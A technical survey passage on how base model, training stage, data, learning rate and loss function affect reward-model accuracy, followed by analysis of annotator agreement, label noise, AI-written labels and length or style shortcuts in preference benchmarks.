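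Similar decoders still scored very differently on regression. Falcon3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B both have about 1.6 billion parameters, yet they scored 53.9 and 78.6. They have the same type of architecture and were fine-tuned on the same data, so most of the 25-point gap must come from their earlier training.

### Which stage of training to start from

A chat model goes through several stages of training after pretraining, and a developer can build a reward model from the version released after any of them. The Allen Institute for AI released a version of its Tulu 3 model after each stage, all built on Llama 3.1 8B. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

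Ahrabian and colleagues turned each version into a reward model with rating regression.

| Starting point | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| After DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Final Tulu 3 model | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

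Supervised fine-tuning added 11.3 points (15.5%), nearly all of them outside the easy Chat section. The two later stages then lowered the score by 4 points, or about 5%. The loss in Reasoning is odd, because the last stage was supposed to improve mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that most of the section's pairs are about code, but they don't settle on an explanation.

The decline after supervised fine-tuning may not be general. Malik and colleagues ran a similar comparison while developing RewardBench 2, using the Bradley–Terry loss and about 350,000 pairs. On their benchmark, the pretrained Llama model scored 64.9 and the three Tulu versions scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. Although the average barely changed between the first Tulu version and the last, Factuality rose from 73.3 to 76.4, while Safety fell from 89.8 to 86.4 and Focus from 88.9 to 84.8. Meta's own chat version of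 the same Llama model scored 72.8.

In both studies, reward models were more accurate when they started from a model already trained to answer requests, by 11 points in one study and 3 to 8 in the other. Such training may also partly explain why decoder reward models are more accurate than encoders, which seldom receive it.

### Ordinary benchmarks as predictors

The 40-model comparison took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to choose a base model. They collected results on 33 common benchmarks and calculated how closely each correlated with RewardBench scores across the 40 models. Several had correlations of 0.8 or more. The best predictor was ANLI, an adversarial version of the sentence-pair test MNLI. These correlations probably apply to the regression models, because the paper reports that all models scored about 90% to 95% on Chat,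 and only the regression models did.

A high correlation across models from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters mostly shows that a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A developer usually wants to choose among strong ones. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore also measured coverage, the share of the top $k$ reward models whose base models are in the benchmark's own top $k$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\text{top } k \text{ on the benchmark} \;\cap\; \text{top } k \text{ on RewardBench}|}{k}.$$

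They kept benchmarks that identified at least two of the top five and seven of the top ten. They found that even these benchmarks had too little coverage near the top to be used for choosing a model.

Ahrabian and colleagues used regression to select and combine five predictors: the coding tests MBPP+ and HumanEval+, the toxicity test ToxiGen, the instruction-following test IFEval, and the number of parameters. The regression's coverage of the top five to ten models was on average 18 points higher than that of the best single benchmark. However, they fitted the final version to all 40 models and measured its coverage on the same 40, so it would probably do less well on new models. They also estimated how familiar each model was with different kinds of text, such as books and code. Adding these estimates reduced the average prediction error from 3.2 to 1.7 points.

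### Base model and data mixture together

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, all with the Bradley–Terry loss. They used two collections of preference pairs, the Tulu mix (270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o) and the Skywork mix (80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets). The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination across learning rates, numbers of passes and random seeds.

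| Base model | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

The order of the base models can reverse with the choice of data, so a ranking from one dataset doesn't reliably predict which model will do best on another. Llama 8B beats Qwen by about 6 points when both are trained on either mix alone, but Qwen is half a point ahead when the mixes are combined. Qwen also beat Llama by 7.4 points in the Bradley–Terry runs of Ahrabian and colleagues.

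For the three 7B and 8B models in the table, the Skywork mix gave a higher average than the Tulu mix with less than a third as many pairs, but the two mixes had different strengths. With the fine-tuned Tulu 8B model, replacing the Tulu mix with the Skywork mix raised Focus from 71.3 to 93.7 and lowered Factuality from 74.3 to 62.9. Training on both mixes usually kept most of each advantage. Malik and colleagues found that training on only part of a mix reduced accuracy.

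Qwen's gain of 8.8 points from using both mixes looks like an outlier. More than four fifths of it came from Ties and precise instruction following, the two smallest domains, which together have 262 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. A striking claim about mathematics also comes from a small domain. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.6 and the best 70-billion-parameter model 69.9, a difference of three prompts out of 183.

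Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the score by 4.0 points for Tulu and 3.3 for Llama. Replacing the fine-tuned Tulu 8B model with Llama 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model, raised it by 4.6. In these runs, changing the post-training affected the score about as much as a ninefold increase in size.

### Learning rate and number of passes

Malik and colleagues trained reward models for up to three passes over the data, instead of the usual one, and found that a second pass often helps.

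| Base model | Data | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu mix | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu mix | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu mix | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork mix | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tulu mix | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Some of these differences are probably noise. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues later used for reinforcement learning, two pairs have the same listed settings, yet the scores differ by 0.9 points in one pair and 1.0 in the other. The gains of 0.3 and 1.1 from a second pass are about that size or smaller. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 are more convincing, as is the steady decline at the highest learning rate.

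Both the learning rate and the number of passes control how far training moves the weights, so one can partly replace the other. Two passes at the lowest rate gave almost the same score as one pass at three times that rate. This may explain why the older rule worked for others. Wang and colleagues found that a second pass over their 6,766 pairs, a set one-fortieth the size of the Tulu mix, sharply raised the validation loss and lowered RewardBench accuracy. Their base model had 70 billion parameters, and a model that large can quickly memorise so few pairs.

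The learning rate affected accuracy more than the number of passes over the data did. With two passes over the Tulu mix, accuracy differed by 10.6 points between the best and worst of the three learning rates. EvalForge's small DeBERTa was even more sensitive, and its accuracy fell to chance at two and a half times the learning rate that had worked.

### Accuracy by dataset and number of pairs

Reward models trained in the same way can have very different accuracies on different datasets. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), a study of text generation, trained reward models on four datasets with identical settings: two passes, a learning rate of 0.000005 and batches of 64. For each dataset, it set aside 10% of the pairs for testing, then trained one model on the remaining pairs and another on a tenth of them.

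| Dataset | All training pairs | A tenth of them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 70.2% | 62.4% | 7.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 69.5% | 6.7 |
| OpenRLHF mixture | 85.6% | 77.9% | 7.7 |
| Argilla | 92.3% | 82.5% | 9.8 |

The 22-point range in the first column does not mean that the Argilla model is a better judge than the HH-RLHF model, because each model was tested only on pairs from its own dataset, and some datasets have clearer differences between responses or more consistent labels. It is also unclear from the paper whether all the models had the same backbone. Berdoz and colleagues reached 93.0% using a tenth of Nectar, another preference dataset, which is higher than any of the models trained on full datasets. In-distribution accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without other models' scores on the same pairs.

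The number of pairs had a more uniform effect. Training on ten times as many added 7 to 10 points on every dataset, or 2 to 3 points per doubling if each doubling added the same amount.

Comparing datasets requires testing the resulting models on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work from their group in which Llama 3 70B scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's Chat Hard section after training on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant's conversations or the first HelpSteer dataset. After training on HelpSteer2, it scored above 80%. HH-RLHF has over 160,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 about 10,000, so here a small, carefully annotated dataset produced a much more accurate reward model than a large one with noisy labels.

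A fixed test can still favour models trained on certain data. On Chat Hard, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model beat Wang and colleagues' best model by 91.4 to 85.7. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the three parts of Chat Hard with human labels, but the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points on the three parts labelled with GPT-4's help. Its training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged, so it may have learned GPT-4's particular preferences.

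Several projects have used Llama 3.1 8B as a base, and their RewardBench 2 results show the effect of a much larger dataset.

| Reward model | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, Skywork mix | 80,000 | 70.5 |
| Skywork's first model | 80,000 | 73.1 |
| Malik and colleagues, both mixes | 350,000 | 72.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | 84.1 |

The successor to Skywork's first model scored 11 points higher and was trained on over 300 times as many pairs. The largest gains were in precise instruction following (42.5 to 66.3), mathematics (62.8 to 77.6) and factuality (69.9 to 84.6). Safety and Focus were already above 93. Skywork also changed how it labelled and filtered the pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality. If quantity were the only cause, each doubling of the number of pairs would have added about 1.3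 points on average, less than Berdoz and colleagues found on in-distribution tests.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. Its dataset has 40,476 human comparisons, more than four times as many as the previous HelpSteer dataset, and specialists made the science, programming and multilingual ones. The paper's best reward model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which has similar categories to RewardBench but is harder. That was around 10 points above the previous best, but the earlier models differed from it in more than their training data.

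### Loss functions

The standard Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strongly an annotator preferred the chosen response. HelpSteer2-Preference records this as a strength $m$: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. With $d$ for the margin between the two scores, Wang and colleagues compared the standard loss with two others that use the strength:

$$L_{\text{standard}} = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad L_{\text{shifted}} = -\log \sigma(d - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(d).$$

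The shifted loss, from Meta's work on Llama 2, requires a larger margin when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has the same effect as including a pair $m$ times in the data. The table shows all three losses for the two bear stories, whose margin was 0.8.

| Annotator's verdict | Standard | Shifted | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better ($m = 1$) | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
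| Much better ($m = 3$) | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.11 |

The two new losses differ most when the model already ranks the pair correctly. If the annotator found one story much better and the model already scores it 3 points higher, the slope of the shifted loss still has a magnitude of 0.5, so training keeps widening the gap. The slope of the scaled loss has a magnitude of only 0.14. The scaled loss therefore gives strong preferences more weight without setting a target for the gap between the scores.

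Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with each loss. They also trained it with regression on helpfulness ratings alone, which minimises $(r - y)^2$ for a score $r$ and a rating $y$. They then repeated the three pairwise runs, starting from the trained regression model. The table shows RewardBench scores.

| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
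| Rating regression | 93.0 | – |
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Shifted | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression beat the standard loss by 1.5 points, and the scaled loss closed most of that gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Combining ratings and comparisons worked best, but the score fell from 93.7 to 92.9 when they replaced the direct comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings, so direct comparisons seem to contain information that the ratings don't.

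These differences are small for RewardBench, where sampling error alone can move a score by about a point. Wang and colleagues also chose the learning rate from three values and reported the highest RewardBench score among up to four saved versions of each model. Selecting results by their test scores makes all the scores somewhat too high and could easily change the order of losses whose scores are a point apart.

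In the 40-model study, the gap between regression and the standard loss was much larger. Regression did better for 37 of the 40 base models and averaged 75.6 against 62.6. The gap was 15.8 points for Gemma 2 9B, the best regression model, although Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that it shrinks for stronger models. The gap more likely comes from unstable training on very few pairs. One of the Llama 8B models that Malik and colleagues trained with the standard loss on the Tulu mix scored 89.3 on RewardBench, about 20 points more than the same base model reached with 6,766 pairs and more than any of the 40 regression models.

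Wang and colleagues also tried a form of joint scoring in which the model writes which response is better. It scored 90.0, or 88.1 when the model also learned to write the annotator's explanation first, compared with 91.5 for ordinary separate scoring. Earlier experiments found joint scoring 1 to 4 points better than separate scoring, but their models produced a score or preference directly. The advantage may depend on that format or on the amount of data.

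### The settings in order of effect

The table ranks the settings by the largest effect anyone measured. Points on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are not equivalent.

| Change | Test | Effect in points | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama default to the best base model in its size group | RewardBench | 3.1 to 14.3 | 4% to 26% |
| Bradley–Terry to rating regression, average of 40 models | RewardBench | 13 | 21% |
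| Pretrained model to one with supervised fine-tuning | RewardBench | 11.3 | 15.5% |
| The same, with about 350,000 pairs | RewardBench 2 | 3.3 | 5% |
| Skywork's first dataset to its second | RewardBench 2 | 11.0 | 15% |
| Worst to best of three learning rates, two passes | RewardBench 2 | 10.6 | 20% |
| Ten times as many pairs | In-distribution | 6.7 to 9.8 | 10% to 13% |
| Better single mix to both mixes, 7B and 8B models | RewardBench 2 | 1.5 to 8.8 | 2% to 14% |
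| 8 to 70 billion parameters | RewardBench 2 | 3.3 to 4.0 | 5% to 6% |
| One pass to two | RewardBench 2 | −2.7 to 3.5 | −5% to 6% |
| Bradley–Terry to rating regression, 70B model | RewardBench | 1.5 | 2% |

The gains in the top two rows are probably larger than a developer would see today, because both depend on Bradley–Terry runs with fewer than 7,000 pairs. With a large dataset and a suitable learning rate, the choice of loss matters little, and the data and the base model's earlier training matter most. Of the settings with large effects, the learning rate takes the least effort to get right.

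Each of these changes alone is smaller than the 29-point gap on RewardBench 2 between the OpenAssistant encoder and the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 decoder, but those two models differ in several of these settings.

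## Studies of annotator agreement

A test label usually records one person's choice, and another person might have picked the other response. A reward model's input doesn't identify the labeller, so the model will get some of these pairs wrong however good it is. The number of these errors depends on how often people agree.

### Measured agreement

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Two labellers picked the same summary 72% of the time, and OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points) on the same task. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same policy, to about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a person's. It rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, which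 suggests that much of the disagreement came from details one person had missed rather than lasting differences in taste.

OpenAI had also kept only labellers who agreed with its researchers often enough during training, and it later dismissed the weakest. A random sample of the public would probably agree less.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced the InstructGPT models, reports similar figures. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. This figure doesn't measure how often two crowdworkers agreed.

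Agreement also depends on the type of question and on the instructions. *RMB* (2024), which introduced one of the benchmarks Zang used, reports 70% agreement among student annotators on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes images, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75% when the instructions were rewritten after several pilot rounds.

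Wang and colleagues report the highest recent figure, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements closest to each other and dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2 points. They calculated kappa after this filtering, which accounts for part of the high figure.

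The spread of preferences in the dataset allows a rough conversion from kappa to percentage agreement. A kappa of 0.89 implies an average squared difference of about 0.9 between two annotators. Annotators who pick different winners are at least 2 points apart, or 4 when squared, so they can disagree on the winner in at most about 22% of cases. After filtering, they therefore agree on the winner in at least about 78% of cases.

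Some newer test sets can't be used to estimate annotator agreement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users and leaves out ties when calculating accuracy. With so many voters, no individual's taste dominates the test, but each comparison has only one vote, so nobody knows how often a second user would have voted the same way.

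### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first response in a pair. The best prediction of one person's choice is the more popular response, which is right with probability $c$. Two people chosen at random agree with probability $a$, because they can both pick the first response or both pick the second:

$$c = \max(p,\, 1-p), \qquad a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other, the best predictor always picks the majority choice and is right 80% of the time, but two people agree only 68% of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without detecting anything they miss, because individual tastes and lapses of attention also affect each person's choices.

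For a single pair, solving the second equation gives $c = (1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. For a whole dataset, the ceiling also depends on how the disagreement is distributed. Take an average agreement of 73%. If people are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best predictor gets all of the first kind and half of the second, which is 73%. If every pair has the same split, the ceiling is 84%. These are the two extremes, because $c$ is never smaller than $a$ and the square root is a concave function, so variation between pairs can only lower the average. With $a$ and $c$ now standing for averages over the dataset,

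$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The table applies this to the figures above, taking RMB's percentages as agreement between two annotators.

| Labels | Agreement | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 72% | 72% to 83% |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
| InstructGPT, separate labellers | 77.3% | 77% to 87% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 70% to 82% |
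| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 86% to 92% |

Another OpenAI result narrows the range for the summaries. Taking the majority choice of three labellers instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote would have raised it to 78% if every pair had the same split, and not at all if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others. The actual result is close to the first case, so the ceiling is probably a little over 80%. This estimate treats researchers and labellers as one population, and the percentages have errors of a few points.

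InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those labellers agreed with each other. The highest achievable accuracy could have been more than 10 points higher, so matching the agreement rate doesn't show that the models had reached the limit. Some of their accuracy was also specific to the labellers they were trained on. When OpenAI's researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth, accuracy fell to 69.6%.

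The ceiling on accuracy applies when the model predicts a single label from an unknown person. It is higher if the test uses majority votes or leaves out contested pairs, as HelpSteer3-Preference does, or if the model has information about the annotator.

### The claim of a 60% to 70% ceiling

In *RewardBench*, Lambert and colleagues write that Anthropic's and OpenAI's older test sets have accuracy ceilings between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree. They cite *Secrets of RLHF*, but that paper reports a range of 0.6 to 0.7 for agreement, not accuracy. Agreement in that range allows a ceiling anywhere from 60% to 82%.

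RewardBench's results rule out a 70% limit on accuracy. On 9,000 of OpenAI's summary pairs, the OpenAssistant encoder scored 76.7% and Better-PairRM 73.2%. On 6,192 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model scored 75.7%. Sampling error is about 1 point for each score. OpenAssistant's model card reports only 71.5% on held-out summaries, so some of RewardBench's pairs may have been in the model's training data, but 71.5% is still above 70%.

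Anthropic's 63% agreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers can't be used to calculate a ceiling on model accuracy for HH-RLHF, because the formula assumes that both people come from the same population. If crowdworkers always agreed with each other but often disagreed with the researchers, a model could in principle predict the crowdworkers' labels perfectly.

Low scores on these datasets were partly due to the models' limitations. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) collects OpenAI's early results on summaries, in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model matched between 57.4% and 67.5% of labels, depending on the subset. On the subset where it scored 57.4%, a 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 62.3% with the same labels, so annotator disagreement can't explain the difference.

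The OpenAssistant encoder and the OpenLLaMA model both score high on the same test sets but close to chance on RewardBench's four main sections, so high scores on those test sets don't prove that a reward model is good either.

### Wrong labels

Some labels are mistakes. If a model orders a share $A$ of the pairs correctly and a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random, the measured accuracy is

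$$A(1-e) + (1-A)e.$$

The second term accounts for wrong predictions that count as right because the label is also wrong. When a fifth of the labels are flipped, a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 72% + 2% = 74%, and one that is right on 80% scores 68%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points, and detecting it takes more than four times as many test pairs if the two results are independent.

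Annotators' errors are rarely random. They are probably more common on pairs of responses that are close in quality, where the model is also more likely to be wrong. Annotators who share a bias, such as trusting a confident tone, also make systematic errors, and a model that learns the same bias is marked correct on the test when it repeats those errors.

In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaging the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, the response labelled as better is "That's a tough one", and the other is a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6%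 of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of those with averages near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

Many of the suspect labels may not be mistakes. If the accuracy ceiling on HH-RLHF is around 75%, about a quarter of the labels are minority choices, and even a perfect predictor of majority opinion would contradict them.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the data by average margin, split it into tenths, and trained a new model on each. The two lowest tenths produced models that were worse than guessing, and the next two produced models that were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful training data. However, GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set for these analyses, so the improvement partly shows that the flipped labels were closer to GPT-4's judgments.

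OpenAI had less success with removing labels. Leaving out labellers with low agreement did not help its summary models, and low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than no labels. Dropping a pair discards any information it held, which flipping the label would recover if the label were wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* reviews other remedies, including softening the labels slightly, as Lin and colleagues did, and using loss functions that limit the influence of suspect pairs.

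A reward model can be more accurate when its training pairs vary in annotator agreement than when they all have high agreement. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 summary comparisons from OpenAI's data, with the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a representative spread and a random selection. The reward model trained on the spread had the highest accuracy on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. In one low-agreement comparison, the vote was 11 to 11, so the label is arbitrary and gives no information about quality. A vote of 22 to 0 gives a reliable label, but the losing summary may be so bad that the model can reject it by some superficial feature. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the tenth of their data with the largest margins wasn't the best tenth to train on alone.

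*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some annotators have a stable preference, some have a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some have none and answer only because the task requires it. In the last case, there is no true label, so neither flipping labels nor taking a majority vote can recover one. A high agreement rate doesn't rule this out, because people without a preference may all rely on the same cue, such as length.

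### Groups with different preferences

People can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, and each person picks their preferred kind 95% of the time. The short answer then gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of the votes. With enough labels, the Bradley–Terry loss would push the margin to $\log(0.59/0.41) = 0.36$.

A pair would get the same margin if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the first response 59% of the time. So a reader can't tell from the score whether there are two groups with firm opposing views or one group with hardly any view. The overall accuracy of 59% also doesn't show that the model predicts 95% of the first group's choices and only 5% of the second's. Given each user's group as an input, the model could reach 95%.

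In practice, reward models may not learn small margins for pairs that divide annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared reward models' margins on such pairs with their margins on pairs where annotators agreed. Some of the Bradley–Terry models were trained on one combined label per pair, which hides disagreement, so large margins were to be expected from them. But models trained on every annotator's label also gave the divisive pairs margins about as large as those of high-agreement pairs.

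A likely reason is that the model has to recognise a divisive pair from its text. The two responses in such a pair often differ in an obvious way, for example when one refuses the request, and the model may score this as a large difference in quality. PPO would then reward the policy as strongly for taking one side of a divisive question as for writing something nearly everyone prefers, and accuracy would not show this.

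### Labels written by an AI

Many preference datasets replace human annotators with a language model. UltraFeedback, for example, uses GPT-4. An AI annotator can be much more consistent than a crowd, so the highest achievable accuracy on its labels can be close to 100%. But accuracy on such a test measures agreement with the AI, not with people. Suppose a reward model matches the AI on 90% of pairs and the AI matches people on 70%. The reward model then matches people on between 60% and 80%, or 66% if the two kinds of disagreement are independent.

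How well AI labels match human labels depends on who the human annotators are. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test on 209 pairs in which annotators could also call the responses equal. GPT-4's labels matched those of trained in-house annotators 64% of the time and those of annotators hired from the general public 44% of the time, which is still somewhat better than guessing among three possible answers. The sample is small, but a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

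Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, got a more favourable result with GPT-3.5. They compared the majority choice of three people on 500 pairs with the choices of a fourth person and of GPT-3.5. The fourth person scored 62.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 60.5%, a difference within sampling error. However, they gave half a point when only one of the two choices being compared was "equal". About 31% of the majority choices were "equal", so an annotator who always gave that answer would score about 65%, more than either. The result is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 judges like a person, especially since GPT-3.5 called 47% of pairs equal.

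On pairs where all three of RMB's annotators made the same choice, AI judges matched them between 76% and 98% of the time, depending on the method and on whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain the mismatches on these pairs, which makes them a cleaner test than pairs on which people disagree.

In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, which scores 86.0% on RewardBench. They also warn that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Newer models should make fewer mistakes on questions with a right answer, but on matters of taste, a stronger model's choices can still differ from its users' preferences.

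### Ratings and rankings

Annotators can compare two responses or rate each one separately. A developer can turn the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response as chosen. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the two methods give the same preferences. Thirteen crowdworkers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in 500 pairs. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three.

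Ratings and comparisons led to different verdicts on 59% of the pairs. Most of these conflicts involve a tie.

| Ratings against direct comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| One method gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ties are common with ratings because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, which leaves few points on the scale to separate them. The two methods gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

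Even these reversals may have little to do with the method, because different people did the ratings and the comparisons. Under the half-point rule for ties, the ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, almost the same as the 62.7% for a fourth person who used the same method as the other three. The method probably has some effect, since averaging three ratings should make them more reliable than one person's choice, but the headline figure of about 60% greatly overstates it. A better experiment would have the same people do both tasks and repeat one of them to measure how often they contradict themselves.

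The workers' explanations suggest how a real conflict could arise. One task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of conditions, and neither response met them all. Workers who compared the two responses directly preferred the second, and one of them liked it because it turned the task into a riddle. Workers who saw the responses separately checked them against the conditions and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Direct comparison draws workers' attention to whatever distinguishes the responses, while rating has them judge each response against the instructions. Conflicts were also more common when the two ratings were close. The ratings differed by 1.58 points on average where both methods picked the same winner, and by 1.28 points where they picked opposite winners.

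The choice between ratings and comparisons can also affect reward models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, both built on Alpaca-7B, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with an older OpenAI model's answers, the model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on ratings did better by less than a point, well within sampling error.

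The researchers repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-large, an encoder, as the backbone and GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Judging method | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Direct comparisons | 43.9% | 47.3% |

Each reward model did better under the method that had produced its training labels, so the conflict also occurs with encoders. It persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both encoders with the same loss. With 553 test prompts, gaps of up to about 6 points could be sampling error if the results were independent, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single gap. GPT-3.5 produced the training labels for both encoders, so their results show a conflict between two ways of asking GPT-3.5 for labels, and only the Alpaca results involve human judges.

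## Tests that change the style, source or type of the responses

A reward model can order a pair correctly for a reason that has little to do with quality. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 70% of a dataset's pairs. A program that counts words and always picks the longer response scores 70% on held-out pairs from that dataset. A model that judges content, and judges it equally well at any length, could also score 70%. The two look identical until someone splits the pairs by length. If $s$ is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, then

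$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a_{\text{long}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{short}},$$

where $a_{\text{long}}$ is the accuracy on those pairs and $a_{\text{short}}$ the accuracy on the rest. The word counter gets 100% of the first group and none of the second. On a new test set where the chosen response is longer in only 30% of pairs, it scores 30%, while the other model still scores 70%.

Researchers call a feature like length a shortcut. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer response matched roughly 55% to 65% of the labels in the three preference datasets they used. Length is therefore a weak predictor, but it is very easy to learn, and later work found models that rely on it far more than these figures justify.

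### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A decoder reward model with 8 billion parameters scored a correct one-sentence answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a few more words to the wrong answer raised it to 4.66. Pairwise accuracy would count the model as right when the correct answer is compared with the short wrong answer, and as wrong when it is compared with the longer one, although the scores barely reflected the error in either case.

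Their benchmark has about 1,400 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, including the wrong ones, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. For knowledge questions, the researchers induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled solutions until they had one correct and one incorrect. They produced every response in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Each prompt gives nine comparisons. In the three "easy" ones the correct response has the richer style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong response has the richer style.

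| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-4 reward model | 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Tulu 2.5, trained on HH-RLHF | 13B | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Tulu 2.5, trained on Nectar | 13B | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
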